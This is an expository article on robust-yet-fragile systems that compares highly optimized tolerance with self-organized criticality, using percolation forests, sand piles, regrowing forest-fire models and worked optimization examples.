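# Robust-yet-fragile systems and highly optimized tolerance

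## Event sizes, heavy tails and the toy forest

A system is robust yet fragile when it tolerates the disturbances that its designers planned for, or that its ancestors survived, but is very sensitive to others. Carlson and Doyle collected examples in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998). A computer network keeps running through moderate swings in traffic and the loss of a router or a line, but it is extremely sensitive to software bugs. An electric grid withstands most faults, but a small, seemingly harmless one can set off a cascade that costs billions of dollars. Organisms tolerate large changes in their surroundings, yet a change to a single gene can kill them. Carlson, a physicist, and Doyle, a control engineer, proposed that optimization under limited resources produces this pattern, and they called the result highly optimized tolerance (HOT). Other researchers explain large failures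 differently. The disagreement matters to anyone who runs a forest, a grid or an AI model that its developers keep patching against the failures they have seen.

Making a system better at handling its usual troubles can leave it more vulnerable to unusual ones, as water pipes show. In a rough, twisting pipe, the flow turns turbulent at a Reynolds number (a measure of the water's momentum relative to its viscosity) below 1,000. A straight, smooth pipe can keep the flow orderly up to about 100,000, so it carries much more water for the same drop in pressure. But a little roughness on the wall, a vibration or a trace of polymer in the water can disrupt the orderly flow and remove the smooth pipe's advantage over the rough one.

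*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) makes a similar claim about economies, that optimization often drives a complex system to a fragile point where disruption can do the most harm. It adds that firms with enough alternative suppliers can escape the fragile regime entirely. This may mean that the fragility is a design choice, but whether that is true in general is disputed.

### Sizes and tails

Event size is the extent of one failure, such as the number of trees burnt, grains moved or customers cut off. Unlike many quantities, event sizes often have no typical value. Newman's review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, illustrates the difference with the heights of people and the populations of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest city in the United States had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

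A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are far more common than in a normal distribution (the bell curve that heights roughly follow). *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) uses a stricter definition, comparing the tail with that of an exponential distribution, which itself allows more large events than the bell curve does. The difference rarely matters below, because the tails discussed easily meet both definitions.

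The heavy tail that matters most here is the power law, in which the chance of an event of size A or larger falls as A to a fixed negative power:

chance of size A or larger = (A / A₀)^(−a)

Here A₀ is the smallest size at which the law holds, and a is the cumulative exponent. Many papers instead quote the exponent of the density, a + 1, which is easy to confuse with a. The density describes the chance of an event of size close to A.

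If a = 1.5 and the smallest event destroys one unit, half of all events destroy less than 1.6 units and the average event destroys 3. About 1 event in 164 is at least ten times the average. A normal distribution with the same average, even with a standard deviation equal to that average, would produce an event that large about once in 10¹⁹ tries. The power law has no scale at which it starts to fall faster, so doubling the size cuts the chance of an event at least that large by a factor of 2.8, whether from 10 units to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

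The exponent a also determines whether an average is useful. When a is above 2, the mean and the variance are both finite, and a long record gives good estimates of them. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the largest event in the record determines the measured spread. When a is 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. The average of any real record is still finite, but it jumps whenever a new largest event arrives and tells little about the next record. Newman shows that the largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/a). For a = 1.5, the largest of a thousand events is of the order of 100 units, about 3% of everything destroyed. For a = 0.5, it is of the order of a million units and can make up much of the total.

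Even when a tail has a finite mean, a small share of events can cause much of the damage. By Newman's formula, the largest 1% of events cause about 22% of total damage when a is 1.5 and about 66% when a is 1.1.

Power-law exponents are easy to get wrong. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with a cumulative exponent of exactly 1.5, plotted their histogram on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, and fitted a line by least squares. The fit gave an exponent of 1.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. That exponent implies a mean event size of 4.8 units, but the true mean is 3. A maximum-likelihood formula, which uses every data point directly, gave 1.500 from the same numbers. Marković and Gros add that other heavy-tailed curves, such as the log-normal, can look just as straight over a limited range. A straight line on such a plot is therefore weak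 evidence of a power law, and weaker evidence of any particular cause.

### A forest planted at random

The rival accounts are easiest to compare on one toy model. Each cell of a large square grid holds a tree with probability ρ, independently of the other cells, so ρ is also the density of the forest. One spark lands on a random cell. If the cell is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads between trees in cells that share a side until the whole connected cluster has burnt. The yield Y is the average share of all the grid's cells that still hold trees after one spark. The model is useful because everything in it can be calculated, though Carlson and Doyle stress that it is not a model of real forestry.

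How much burns depends on how far the clusters reach, and percolation theory studies when randomly filled cells join into connected paths. In an example from Malthe-Sørenssen's textbook *Percolation theory using Python* (2020), each cell of a 4-by-4 grid receives a random number between 0 and 1 and fills once the density rises past that number. The filled cells first form a path from bottom to top at a density of 0.7, or at 0.4 if cells that touch only at a corner also count as neighbours.

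On a grid that small, a different set of random numbers would give a different threshold. As the grid grows, the threshold settles on one value, the critical density, at which connected clusters first span the system. Nobody has an exact formula for it on a square grid where each cell has four neighbours. *Results for a critical threshold, the correction-to-scaling exponent and susceptibility amplitude ratio* (Ziff, 2011) reviews several decades of numerical estimates and gives 0.59274602 ± 0.00000004. Below the critical density, clusters stay small as the grid grows. Above it, one spanning cluster takes up a fixed share of the grid, whatever the grid's size.

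Well above the critical density, that share is nearly all the trees. A tree is outside the spanning cluster only if empty cells surround it, either alone or in a small group. At a density of 0.9, a single tree needs four empty neighbouring cells to be isolated, which happens to 1 tree in 10,000. Larger isolated groups need more empty cells around them and are even rarer. So a spark that hits a tree at this density burns nearly the whole forest.

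The yield follows from two cases. Let P be the chance that a randomly chosen cell, empty or not, belongs to the spanning cluster.

- With probability P the spark hits the spanning cluster. The fire then burns a share P of the grid and leaves ρ − P.
- With probability 1 − P the spark hits an empty cell or a small cluster. On a very large grid the loss is a vanishing share, and ρ is left.

The average over the two cases is

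Y = P(ρ − P) + (1 − P)ρ = ρ − P²

Carlson and Doyle give this formula, and Marković and Gros spell out the two cases. However, Marković and Gros define P as the chance that a given *tree* belongs to the spanning cluster, which would make the yield negative at a density of 0.9. They also place the peak of the curve near a density of 1/2, which is too low for this grid.

| Density ρ | Share of cells in the spanning cluster, P | Yield Y |
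|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.593 (critical) | 0 | 0.593 |
| 0.80 | about 0.80 | about 0.16 |
| 0.90 | about 0.90 | about 0.09 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Below the critical density P is zero, so every added tree raises the yield by a full tree. Above it P² grows faster than ρ, so the yield falls, and the yield curve has a sharp corner at its peak. *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020) lists the exact exponents for two dimensions, which imply that just above the critical density ρ_c, P grows as (ρ − ρ_c)^(5/36). P² therefore grows as the 5/18 power of the excess density, and its curve starts out vertical. Overshooting by a tenth of a percentage point causes more than half the loss of overshooting by a full point. Since the yield keeps falling all the way to full density, the best density for a forest planted at random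 is the critical one.

At this optimum, about 41% of the ground is bare, yet planting slightly more would sharply reduce the yield. Fire sizes also have an extremely heavy tail. From the same exponents, the chance that a spark starts a fire of A trees or more falls with a cumulative exponent of only 5/91, about 0.055, so fires at least ten times as large are just 12% less likely. Because this exponent is far below 1, the largest fires dominate the average. On an unbounded grid even these fires burn a vanishing share of the cells, so the yield at the critical density still equals the density. On a small grid they burn a noticeable share, which lowers and rounds the peak. Carlson and Doyle simulated a 32-by-32 grid and compared the random forest near its critical density with several planned ones. The random forest had the fewest trees and the largest fires on average.

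When trees are planted at random, every cell has the same chance of holding one, so the average yield does not depend on the hazard distribution, meaning how likely a spark is to strike each place. Arranging the trees with the sparks in mind raises the yield above 0.9 on the same small grid, but the yield then depends on that distribution.

### Four accounts of large failures

The random forest has one adjustable quantity, its density, and nothing in the model explains why a real system would sit at the critical value. Self-organized criticality (SOC) explains this without a designer. A slowly driven system, such as a sand pile that receives one grain at a time, settles by itself at a critical state, where chance amplifies small triggers into large events. In HOT, a designer or natural selection arranges the parts to protect against known hazards. The system then runs far above the critical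 density, and Marković and Gros attribute its large events to a design that keeps frequent losses small at the expense of large losses from rare disturbances. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) keeps the designer but changes the goal. A risk-averse designer gives up a little average yield to cut off the tail, a variant called constrained optimization with limited deviations (COLD). In feedback control, however, suppressing disturbances of one kind necessarily amplifies others for a wide class of systems, so the designer can only choose where the fragility lies. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* combines HOT and SOC by having optimization itself bring a system to the critical point.

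## The view that large events need no design: self-organized criticality

A forest planted at random reaches its critical density only if someone stops planting at the right moment. In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, described systems that reach a critical point unaided. They mainly wanted to explain 1/f noise and the physical origin of fractals, rather than disasters. In 1/f noise, which turns up in electrical resistors, the flow of the Nile and the brightness of stars, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Fractals are shapes that look alike at every magnification. They proposed that both arise because systems with many interacting parts naturally evolve to a critical point.

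Physicists already knew critical points from phase transitions. A magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism shows fluctuations of all sizes, but only if the experimenter sets the temperature very precisely. Bak and his co-authors claimed that in their systems the critical state is an attractor, meaning that the system moves to it from a distant starting point and returns to it. They compared it to percolation at the critical density, except that nobody has to choose the density. For this reason, they wrote, "no fine tuning is necessary" (quoted in Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015, *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*).

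### The sand pile

Their best-known example is a simplified sand pile on a square grid. Each cell holds some number of grains, and the pile follows four rules:

1. Drop one grain on a randomly chosen cell.
2. If a cell now holds four grains, it topples: it loses all four and passes one to each of its four neighbours. A cell at the edge has fewer neighbours, so some of its grains fall off the grid.
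3. Topple any neighbour that has reached four, and go on until every cell holds three or fewer.
4. Only then drop the next grain.

An avalanche is all the topplings that follow one grain, and its size is the number of topplings. Here is an avalanche on a grid of nine cells, started by a grain landing in the centre.

| Step | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Grains falling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
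| Before | 2 3 1 | 3 3 2 | 1 2 3 | 0 |
| A grain lands in the centre | 2 3 1 | 3 4 2 | 1 2 3 | 0 |
| The centre topples | 2 4 1 | 4 0 3 | 1 3 3 | 0 |
| The top middle cell topples | 3 0 2 | 4 1 3 | 1 3 3 | 1 |
| The left middle cell topples | 4 0 2 | 0 2 3 | 2 3 3 | 1 |
| The top left corner topples | 0 1 2 | 1 2 3 | 2 3 3 | 2 |

The avalanche has a size of four. Toppling the cells in a different order would have produced the same final grid. The pile held 20 grains before the drop and 17 afterwards, so its density fell from 2.2 grains per cell to 1.9.

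The loss of grains over the edge helps hold the pile's density steady. When the pile is sparse, most grains stay where they land, avalanches die out before they reach the edge, and the density rises. When nearly every cell holds three grains, a single added grain can set off an avalanche that sweeps the grid and tips many grains over the edge, and the density falls. At a density between these extremes, one grain leaves, on average, for every grain that arrives. This density approaches 17/8, or 2.125, as the grid grows. The physicist Grassberger conjectured this value, and Caracciolo and Sportiello confirmed it analytically in 2012. The density also strays less from its average on larger grids.

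The balance between grains added and grains lost also explains why avalanches must differ so much in size. Grains leave only at the edge, and each toppling moves a grain one cell in an effectively random direction. The number of steps a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. To keep the pile in balance, each added grain must therefore cause a few hundred topplings on average on a grid 100 cells wide, and about a hundred times as many on a grid 1,000 cells wide. Many grains land on a cell with room to spare and cause no toppling, so the average can be that high only if some avalanches are very large.

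The argument depends on slow driving and fast relaxation. If new grains fell while an avalanche was still running, avalanches would merge into a continuous flow.

In a two-dimensional self-organized critical sandpile, the average cell is well short of toppling. A system-wide avalanche is possible at any time, but most grains do not cause one. Self-organized critical systems are often misread as having every part close to toppling. Watkins and colleagues point out that this is true only of the one-dimensional pile, where nearly every site ends up at its threshold and the smallest push runs through the whole system. Bak and his co-authors called that case trivial.

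### A forest that regrows

In the sand pile, the grains that build the pile also trigger its avalanches, so nothing obviously corresponds to a spark. Drossel and Schwabl's 1992 forest-fire model, which Henley had proposed in essentially the same form three years earlier, separates growth from ignition. An older model by Bak, Chen and Tang had tree growth but no lightning. When growth was slow, it produced regular spiral-shaped fire fronts, according to *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model*. Drossel and Schwabl added rare lightning.

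Trees grow on empty cells at a rate p, and lightning strikes at a much lower rate f. When lightning hits a tree, the whole connected cluster burns before any new tree can grow. Only the ratio θ = p/f matters. To simulate the model, a computer picks θ cells at random, plants a tree in each empty one, strikes one random cell, and repeats. So θ is the number of growth attempts between strikes.

The average loss follows directly. If the forest has density ρ, a share 1 − ρ of the attempts hit empty ground, so (1 − ρ)θ new trees grow between strikes. In a steady state the strikes must remove as many as grow:

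average number of trees burnt per strike = (1 − ρ)θ

With θ = 1,000, the density settles near 0.40, so a strike burns about 600 trees on average, including strikes that hit bare ground. Rarer lightning makes the average fire larger.

Self-organized criticality is a claim about how fires of different sizes make up that average. Early simulations suggested that, as θ grows without limit, fire sizes follow a power law with a cumulative exponent of about 0.15. Fires of at least ten times a given size would then be only about 29% rarer than fires of at least that size. If fires ranged from one tree to a million and followed this law exactly, half would burn fewer than 50 trees. About 6% would burn 100,000 trees or more, and these would account for about 86% of all trees burnt. For finite θ, the power law holds only up to a largest size, which grows slightly faster than θ.

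The forest reaches this state through a cycle of growth and burning. A fire leaves a bare patch, and trees grow back there at random. While the patch is sparse, a lightning strike burns only a few trees. Once the patch has filled in beyond the critical density, the next strike burns most of the trees. Nobody has to choose the density. Researchers who ran simulations in the 1990s stressed that θ doesn't need an exact value either, since a wide range of rates works as long as growth is slow compared with burning and lightning is rare compared with growth.

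### What the account implies for robustness

A self-organized critical system has no particular hazards that it withstands well. Nobody arranged the grains or trees to suit a forecast of hazards, so no forecast can turn out wrong. If the grains in the sand pile started to land mostly on one side, they would leave the grid somewhat sooner and the avalanches would be somewhat smaller on average, but no new weakness would appear. Bak and his co-authors described the critical state as insensitive to the details of the model in this sense. The forest-fire model is a little more sensitive to such changes. If lightning stops striking a region, the region keeps filling with trees far past the critical density and burns badly when a strike finally comes.

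On a large grid, the yield of the self-organized forest again equals its density, about 0.41 in the largest simulations. That is below the yield of a random forest held at the critical density, and far below that of the planned forests, because much of the ground is always recovering from an earlier fire.

The third consequence is that the trigger of an avalanche does not explain its size. In the nine-cell pile above, a grain causes no toppling if it lands on any of five cells, one if it lands on the bottom right corner, and four if it lands on any of the other three. The grain is the same each time, so an investigator who looked for something unusual in the trigger of the largest avalanche would find nothing. The difference lies in the arrangement that earlier grains left behind. Bak and Paczuski concluded in 1995 that no quick fix can stabilize such a system, because even if one catastrophe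 is prevented, others will still occur.

Bak went further for earthquakes, arguing that the crust is in essentially the same state before a large one as before a small one. But Watkins and colleagues note that event sizes in these models stay correlated over long times. For example, a pile that has just lost many grains cannot produce another huge avalanche until new grains have replaced them. So forecasters can estimate the odds of a large event, even if they cannot predict the event itself.

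### Whether the models are critical

Critics have questioned whether the sand pile is self-organized, because someone must hold back the next grain until the last avalanche has ended. In the late 1990s they compared this supervisor to a babysitter or a farmer, and argued that a modeller who requires infinitely slow driving has tuned a rate to zero. The usual reply is that driving only has to be slow enough, which is a much weaker demand than tuning to an exact temperature, and that many natural systems do load slowly and release fast. This reply seems fair for the sand pile but is less convincing for the forest-fire model, which also needs lightning to be rare.

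The sand pile has also turned out to be a poor example of criticality. At a true critical point, avalanche distributions from grids of different sizes should fall on a single curve once they are rescaled. Marković and Gros found that no single rescaling works. Large avalanches fit a cumulative exponent of 0.31, and small ones fit 0.15. A tenfold increase in size makes avalanches 51% rarer with the first exponent and 29% rarer with the second. Experiments on real sand did not find robust power laws, though piles of rice came closer. Later analysis also found that the model's noise falls off as 1/f² rather than the 1/f it was meant to explain.

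Defenders answer with better models. In the Manna model, a toppling cell sends its grains to randomly chosen neighbours, while the Oslo model imitates a rice pile. The two models give the same exponents, and the Manna model's do not change with the layout of the grid. Watkins and colleagues conclude that few systems show self-organized criticality "in all its glory", but that those few work as Bak and his co-authors envisaged. They also concede that the hard evidence is mostly numerical and that the phenomenon is almost certainly not ubiquitous. This work shows that a system can tune itself, but not that a given forest or power grid has done so. A power law in event sizes does not prove it, since some sand pile models produce one without any correlation between distant parts.

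The forest-fire model has fared worse. Grassberger's 2002 paper *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model* reported simulations on grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 cells, with θ as high as 256,000. Earlier work had concluded that the density approaches 0.408 as θ grows, and that the remaining gap shrinks as 1/√θ. If so, each fourfold increase in θ should add half as much density as the one before.

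| θ | Measured density | Gain over the row above | Gain if it halved each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3976 | | |
| 4,000 | 0.4027 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |
| 16,000 | 0.4054 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 |
| 64,000 | 0.4079 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 256,000 | 0.4107 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |

The gains in density stop shrinking, and the last density is already above the supposed limit. Some of Grassberger's measurements lay 100 standard deviations from the earlier extrapolation. The distribution of fire sizes also kept changing, with a bump of extra-large fires that grew with θ, and two reasonable ways of estimating the exponent gave 0.19 and 0.11. He concluded that the earlier power laws were transient, holding only over the range that computers had been able to reach.

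He also explained why they had looked so convincing. The forest consists of patches, most of them far below or far above the critical density, and very little of it is at the critical point. Fires vary widely in size because patches do, and because the largest fires spread from one patch to the next. Grassberger conjectured that the overall density would eventually reach 0.593, the percolation value, but he roughly estimated that this would require a θ of 10⁴⁰, which no computer or real forest will ever approach.

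*Self-organization without conservation* (2009) also concludes that the steady state of the forest-fire model is not critical, and extends this conclusion to a well-known earthquake model. The suspected reason is the lack of conservation. In the sandpile, toppling conserves sand, so grains can leave only at the edge, which forces avalanches to grow with the grid. Fire destroys trees wherever it burns, and the average fire size is determined by θ, not by the size of the grid.

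Palmieri and Jensen (2020), in *The Forest Fire Model*, accept most of this and defend the model anyway. They agree that its true large-scale behaviour is out of reach and show how easily it can be misjudged. Their density curves for θ between 250 and 1,000 coincide after rescaling but diverge at higher θ. But they also found that large clusters start to appear at a density of about 0.4, which is where the forest spends much of its time. The size of the largest cluster follows a clean scaling law, at least for θ up to 4,000.

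Palmieri and Jensen make a weaker claim, that the system wanders through a broad region of high susceptibility and never settles at a critical point. Rain behaves this way. Vapour builds up over the ocean, sometimes past the level at which heavy rain starts, and the rain then brings it back below that level. Brain scans show a similar pattern. In an ordinary phase transition, the region should narrow to a point in a system as large as the atmosphere, but it stays broad. Palmieri and Jensen therefore regard the model's broken scaling as an asset.

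This may be enough for practical purposes, since a forest manager cares about fires over the four or five orders of magnitude that actually occur, not about the limit of infinite θ. But the weaker claim undermines the best argument for using toy models. Bak and his co-authors justified their crude rules by universality, the principle that systems at a critical point share the same exponents whatever their details. If the model forest only stays near a critical point, its exponents need not carry over to a real forest.

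Białecki, Bagchi and Tutiya (2025), in *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, looked for a forest-fire model that can be solved on paper. They used an endlessly branching network without loops, where each cell has three neighbours, and assumed that the sizes of adjacent clusters are unrelated. In the version they solved, a large cluster is no more likely to burn than a small one, unlike in Drossel and Schwabl's model. Cluster sizes follow a power law up to a point and then fall off roughly exponentially. The power law extends further when a single new tree can join three clusters at once, and further still as fires become less likely to remove a cluster. At least in this variant, it covers all sizes only if someone sets that likelihood to a boundary value, beyond which the forest has no steady state.

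## The view that optimization creates the weakness: highly optimized tolerance

In the sand pile and the regrowing forest, nobody decides where the grains or the trees go. Carlson and Doyle instead assumed a designer who knows the hazard distribution, has a limited amount of some protective resource, and wants the smallest average loss. In the resulting design, events are small where disturbances are common and large where they are rare, and the overall distribution of event sizes often has a heavy tail. This optimization also makes the system do badly when the disturbances change.

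### Where the protection goes

Carlson and Doyle worked out the general argument in a longer paper of 1999. Let p(x) be the chance that a disturbance strikes place x, R(x) the amount of protective resource per unit of area there, and A(x) the size of the event that follows. More protection means smaller events:

A = R^(−β)

The number β measures how quickly losses shrink as protection increases. If firebreaks divide a forest into squares, halving the side of every square doubles the length of firebreak per hectare and cuts the area of a fire to a quarter, so β is 2. A long document split into separate files is one-dimensional, so doubling the number of cuts only halves the pieces, and β is 1.

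Suppose that an event of size A costs A^α. With α = 1 the cost is simply the amount destroyed. The designer minimizes the expected cost

J = ∫ p(x) A(x)^α dx = ∫ p(x) R(x)^(−αβ) dx

while the total resource, ∫ R(x) dx, stays fixed.

Now imagine moving a little of the resource from one place to another. If the design is already the best one, the move cannot lower the cost, so the last unit of resource must save the same amount everywhere. That saving is the derivative of the cost with respect to R, with its sign reversed:

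αβ · p · R^(−αβ−1) = the same number at every x

So p is proportional to R^(αβ+1). Since R = A^(−1/β), this becomes

p ∝ A^(−γ), with γ = α + 1/β

Each extra unit of protection at a place prevents less loss than the one before, so this balance minimizes losses rather than maximizing them. In the forest, with α = 1 and β = 2, γ is 1.5, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best design lets fires grow 100 times larger.

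Newman and colleagues reached the same relation by subtracting the cost of the firebreaks from the yield instead of capping the firebreaks. The relation therefore holds whether firebreaks are limited by a cap or by their cost.

### Four regions

A small example shows what a designer gains and gives up by optimizing. A disturbance strikes one of four regions, with probabilities in the ratio 100 : 25 : 4 : 1. Each region gets a share r of the resource, with the shares adding up to 1, and loses 1/r if it is struck. Here α and β are both 1, so the shares that minimize the expected loss are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which makes them 10/18, 5/18, 2/18 and 1/18. The table compares this design with two simpler ones, equal shares and shares proportional to the probabilities.

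| Region | Chance of a strike | Loss, best design | Loss, equal shares | Loss, proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 1.8 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 3.6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 9 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 18 | 4 | 130 |
| Average loss if the forecast is right | | 2.49 | 4 | 4 |
| Average loss if all regions become equally likely | | 8.1 | 4 | 42.25 |

If the forecast is right, the best design loses 38% less on average than one that divides protection equally among regions. Protecting each region in proportion to its hazard does no better than equal division, because it leaves too little protection for regions that are rarely hit.

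If the hazards become uniform, the tuned design loses twice as much as equal shares, which lose 4 however the hazards are distributed. The tuned design's advantage is gone once about 27% of disturbances strike at random, even if the rest still follow the forecast.

The loss of 18 in the fourth region results from the designer's deliberate choice to protect it lightly, because only one strike in 130 lands there. This kind of fragility would exist even with a perfect forecast. The average loss, by contrast, doubled because the forecast was wrong. The phrase "robust yet fragile" covers both kinds of fragility, but better forecasting helps only with the second.

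### How a thin-tailed hazard gives a heavy-tailed loss

Four regions produce only four event sizes, too few to form a tail. When the hazard varies smoothly from place to place, there are many more sizes, and the relation p ∝ A^(−γ) determines how common each one is.

Start with a hazard that falls exponentially along a line, p = e^(−x), with γ as above. Events have size A at the place where e^(−x) = A^(−γ), and events further out are larger. The chance that a disturbance lands at that place or beyond is also e^(−x). So

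chance of size A or larger = A^(−γ)

which is a power law with cumulative exponent γ. The hazard itself has nothing like a power law in it. The heavy tail arises because event size grows exponentially as one moves away from the places where disturbances are common.

Newman and colleagues showed that a Gaussian hazard on a plane gives exactly the same law, with a cumulative exponent of 1.5. If sparks scatter around a point with the same standard deviation in every direction, about 1.1% land more than three standard deviations away, where the best design allows fires at least 20 times as large as at the centre. One in 66 million lands more than six away, where fires are at least 160,000 times as large. Along a line, the Gaussian gives the same power law with a slowly varying correction factor of 1/√(ln A).

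For a hazard that already has a power-law tail, the exponent depends on the hazard. Let p fall as x^(−(q+1)) along a line, so that the chance of landing beyond x falls as x^(−q). Setting x^(−(q+1)) equal to A^(−γ) gives x = A^(γ/(q+1)). Substituting this into x^(−q) gives

chance of size A or larger ∝ A^(−γq/(q+1))

The exponent is always below γ, so when the hazard is heavy-tailed, the losses have an even heavier tail. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reached the same result by a separate calculation for closely spaced barriers on a line, where γ is 2. With q = 2 the formula gives 4/3, and their simulation came close to that. Newman and colleagues print a general formula that would give 5/3 in this case, but it seems to contain an error, since neither the substitution nor the simulation agrees with it.

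Some hazards produce no tail. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, p is constant, so A is constant too and every fire has the same size. If the designer knows exactly where the next spark will land, the solution is to leave that cell empty, and nothing burns.

Between these extremes, the variation in the hazard limits the range of event sizes. When γ is 1.5, fires that differ in size by a factor of 10,000 require hazards that differ by a factor of a million. If sparks are only ten times as likely in the most dangerous part of the forest as in the safest, the largest fire is less than five times the size of the smallest. This limit is easy to overlook because the shape of the hazard matters little once the hazard varies enough. It isn't obvious that the chance of ignition varies a millionfold across a real forest.

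### Designed forests and a designed sand pile

Carlson and Doyle made the spark probability in their 32-by-32 forest follow the tail of a Gaussian in each direction, so a spark was more than 10²⁰ times as likely in one corner as in the opposite one. They chose the Gaussian to show that power laws can come from a hazard that is very far from a power law.

In one of their two forest designs, they filled the grid with trees except for straight horizontal and vertical lines of empty cells, and searched for the best number and position of the lines. In the resulting design, the lines are close together where sparks are common and far apart where sparks are rare, leaving large rectangles of trees there.

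The other way looks more like evolution. The program starts with an empty grid and plants one tree at a time, always in the cell where it raises the expected yield the most, and never moves a tree. At a density of 0.9 it compares only about a hundred empty cells, although more than 10¹⁴⁰ arrangements with that many trees are possible. This limited search still produced yields above 0.9. The trees formed compact patches separated by clear lines of empty cells, though the pattern was less regular than in the forest with straight lines. Carlson and Doyle concluded that even a small amount of design is enough to produce such states.

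The program keeps planting this forest past the critical density, and the yield keeps rising until a much higher density. Fire sizes have a power-law tail over a range of densities below the one with the highest yield, whereas a randomly planted forest has a power law only at the critical density. So the power law here cannot be a sign of a critical point.

In their 1999 paper, Carlson and Doyle applied the same idea to the sand pile, where designed states also exist at densities above the critical one, about 2.1 grains per cell. No cell can keep more than 3 grains, so the designer has only a little slack and uses it to make lines of lower cells that stop avalanches.

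In two dimensions the theory predicts a cumulative exponent of 1.5, but Carlson and Doyle's simulated forests, built tree by tree, gave about 1. Newman and colleagues used the same method on a 128-by-128 grid, averaged over many hazards, and found good agreement with 1.5. They suspected that the earlier simulations had too few data points. A single optimized forest does have few patches, and by their formula the number grows only as the 2/3 power of the grid's side, so a forest eight times as wide has four times as many.

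### When the sparks move or a barrier fails

The best design has small patches where sparks are likely and large ones where they are rare. If the sparks start to fall evenly, each patch's chance of burning is proportional to its area, so the largest patch becomes the most likely to burn. Carlson and Doyle found that, for a forest designed for Gaussian sparks, the chance of a fire rose in proportion to its size when the sparks were uniform instead.

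For a very large forest with many patches of each size, the formulas for a Gaussian hazard imply a slightly milder result. Each tenfold range of patch sizes covers the same area, so fires of 10 to 100 trees become as common as fires of 1,000 to 10,000. With the expected sparks, fires in each tenfold range were about 32 times rarer than fires in the range below. In a random forest, changing where sparks land doesn't affect how common each fire size is.

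The other weakness is in the barriers, where a single tree in a firebreak can let fire through into the next patch. Carlson and Doyle contrast this with random forests, where small changes like this don't change the distribution of fires.

The damage from a leak depends on which regions it joins. If a barrier between regions 1 and 4 fails in the four-region example, a strike on either destroys both. The loss is then 19.8 in 101 cases out of 130, and the average loss rises from 2.49 to about 16.4. With equal shares, the same failure raises the average from 4 to about 7.1. The increase is much larger in the tuned design because the leak connects the region struck most often to the region with the most at stake.

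The gain from designing barriers also lasts only as long as someone maintains them. In the sand pile, every avalanche that stops at a barrier leaves grains in it, so the barrier gradually fills up. If nobody empties the barriers, the ordinary rules return the pile to the self-organized critical state. In a forest, trees grow back in the firebreaks.

Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly deal with these problems by accepting less than the highest yield. In the model forest, the designer stops planting a little early. This leaves more empty cells, some of them in a checkerboard pattern where sparks are most common, so a flaw or a second spark does less damage. Newman and colleagues' risk-averse designer similarly gives up some yield to limit large losses.

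### Design by natural selection

The argument so far assumes a designer who knows the hazards. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, showed that natural selection can build the same barriers without such a designer. Their organisms were small forests of 16 by 16 cells, with sparks about 77,000 times as likely in one corner as in the opposite one. In every generation each forest produced two offspring, and on average one cell changed in one of the two. Any forest with a yield below 0.4 died, and the least fit died too until at most 1,000 remained.

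The population had two types, which differed only in the yield used to select them. The "tortoises" competed on their average yield over all possible sparks, while the "hares" competed on their yield after a single spark, the same one for all hares in a generation. Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type so that neither could die out.

The hares and the tortoises both evolved from random clutter to compact patches with linear barriers. The hares kept barriers only in the corner with frequent sparks. The tortoises also kept a diagonal barrier near the opposite corner, where sparks almost never fell, and this barrier left room for fewer trees.

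For long periods the hares did better, because they had more trees and the rare sparks didn't come. They took nearly all of the 1,000 places. Then a spark landed in the corner where sparks were rare, burnt most of each hare's trees, and reduced the hares to the 50 places reserved for them. The tortoises briefly spread into the empty places, until the hares outgrew them again and the cycle repeated.

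When there were no reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. If the tortoises took over, they survived permanently, but the hares would grow denser until one rare spark killed them all.

In a run with larger forests (64 by 64 cells), the size distribution of the tortoises' losses had a power-law tail. The hares' distribution had a heavier tail, with additional large losses of almost identical size.

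The experiment separates optimizing for a hazard from adapting to its recent history, though both can be called optimization. The tortoises were optimized for the same hazard as the hares and didn't die. The hares were vulnerable because they had adapted to recent sparks, which hardly ever included a rare one. Zhou and colleagues got broadly similar results when they replaced the tortoises with organisms that saw one spark at a time but mutated slowly, presumably because slow change averages over more sparks. A real designer is never quite in the tortoises' position, because nobody knows every possible disturbance and its true probability, and every estimate comes from a finite record.

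### Data compression as the simplest case

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, removed space from the problem altogether. In their probability-loss-resource model, the designer faces a list of event categories. Category i happens with probability p_i, receives an amount r_i of the resource and causes a loss l_i. The aim is to minimize the average loss

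J = Σ p_i l_i, with l_i = (c/β)(r_i^(−β) − 1) and Σ r_i ≤ R

Here c only sets the unit of loss, and subtracting 1 makes the loss zero when a category has the most resource it can use, r = 1. The method is the same as before, and the best allocation is

r_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β))

The four regions are the case β = 1, apart from the subtracted 1, which doesn't change the best shares. As β approaches 0, the loss approaches −c log r_i, and the problem becomes how to compress data, which the mathematician Claude Shannon had solved in 1948.

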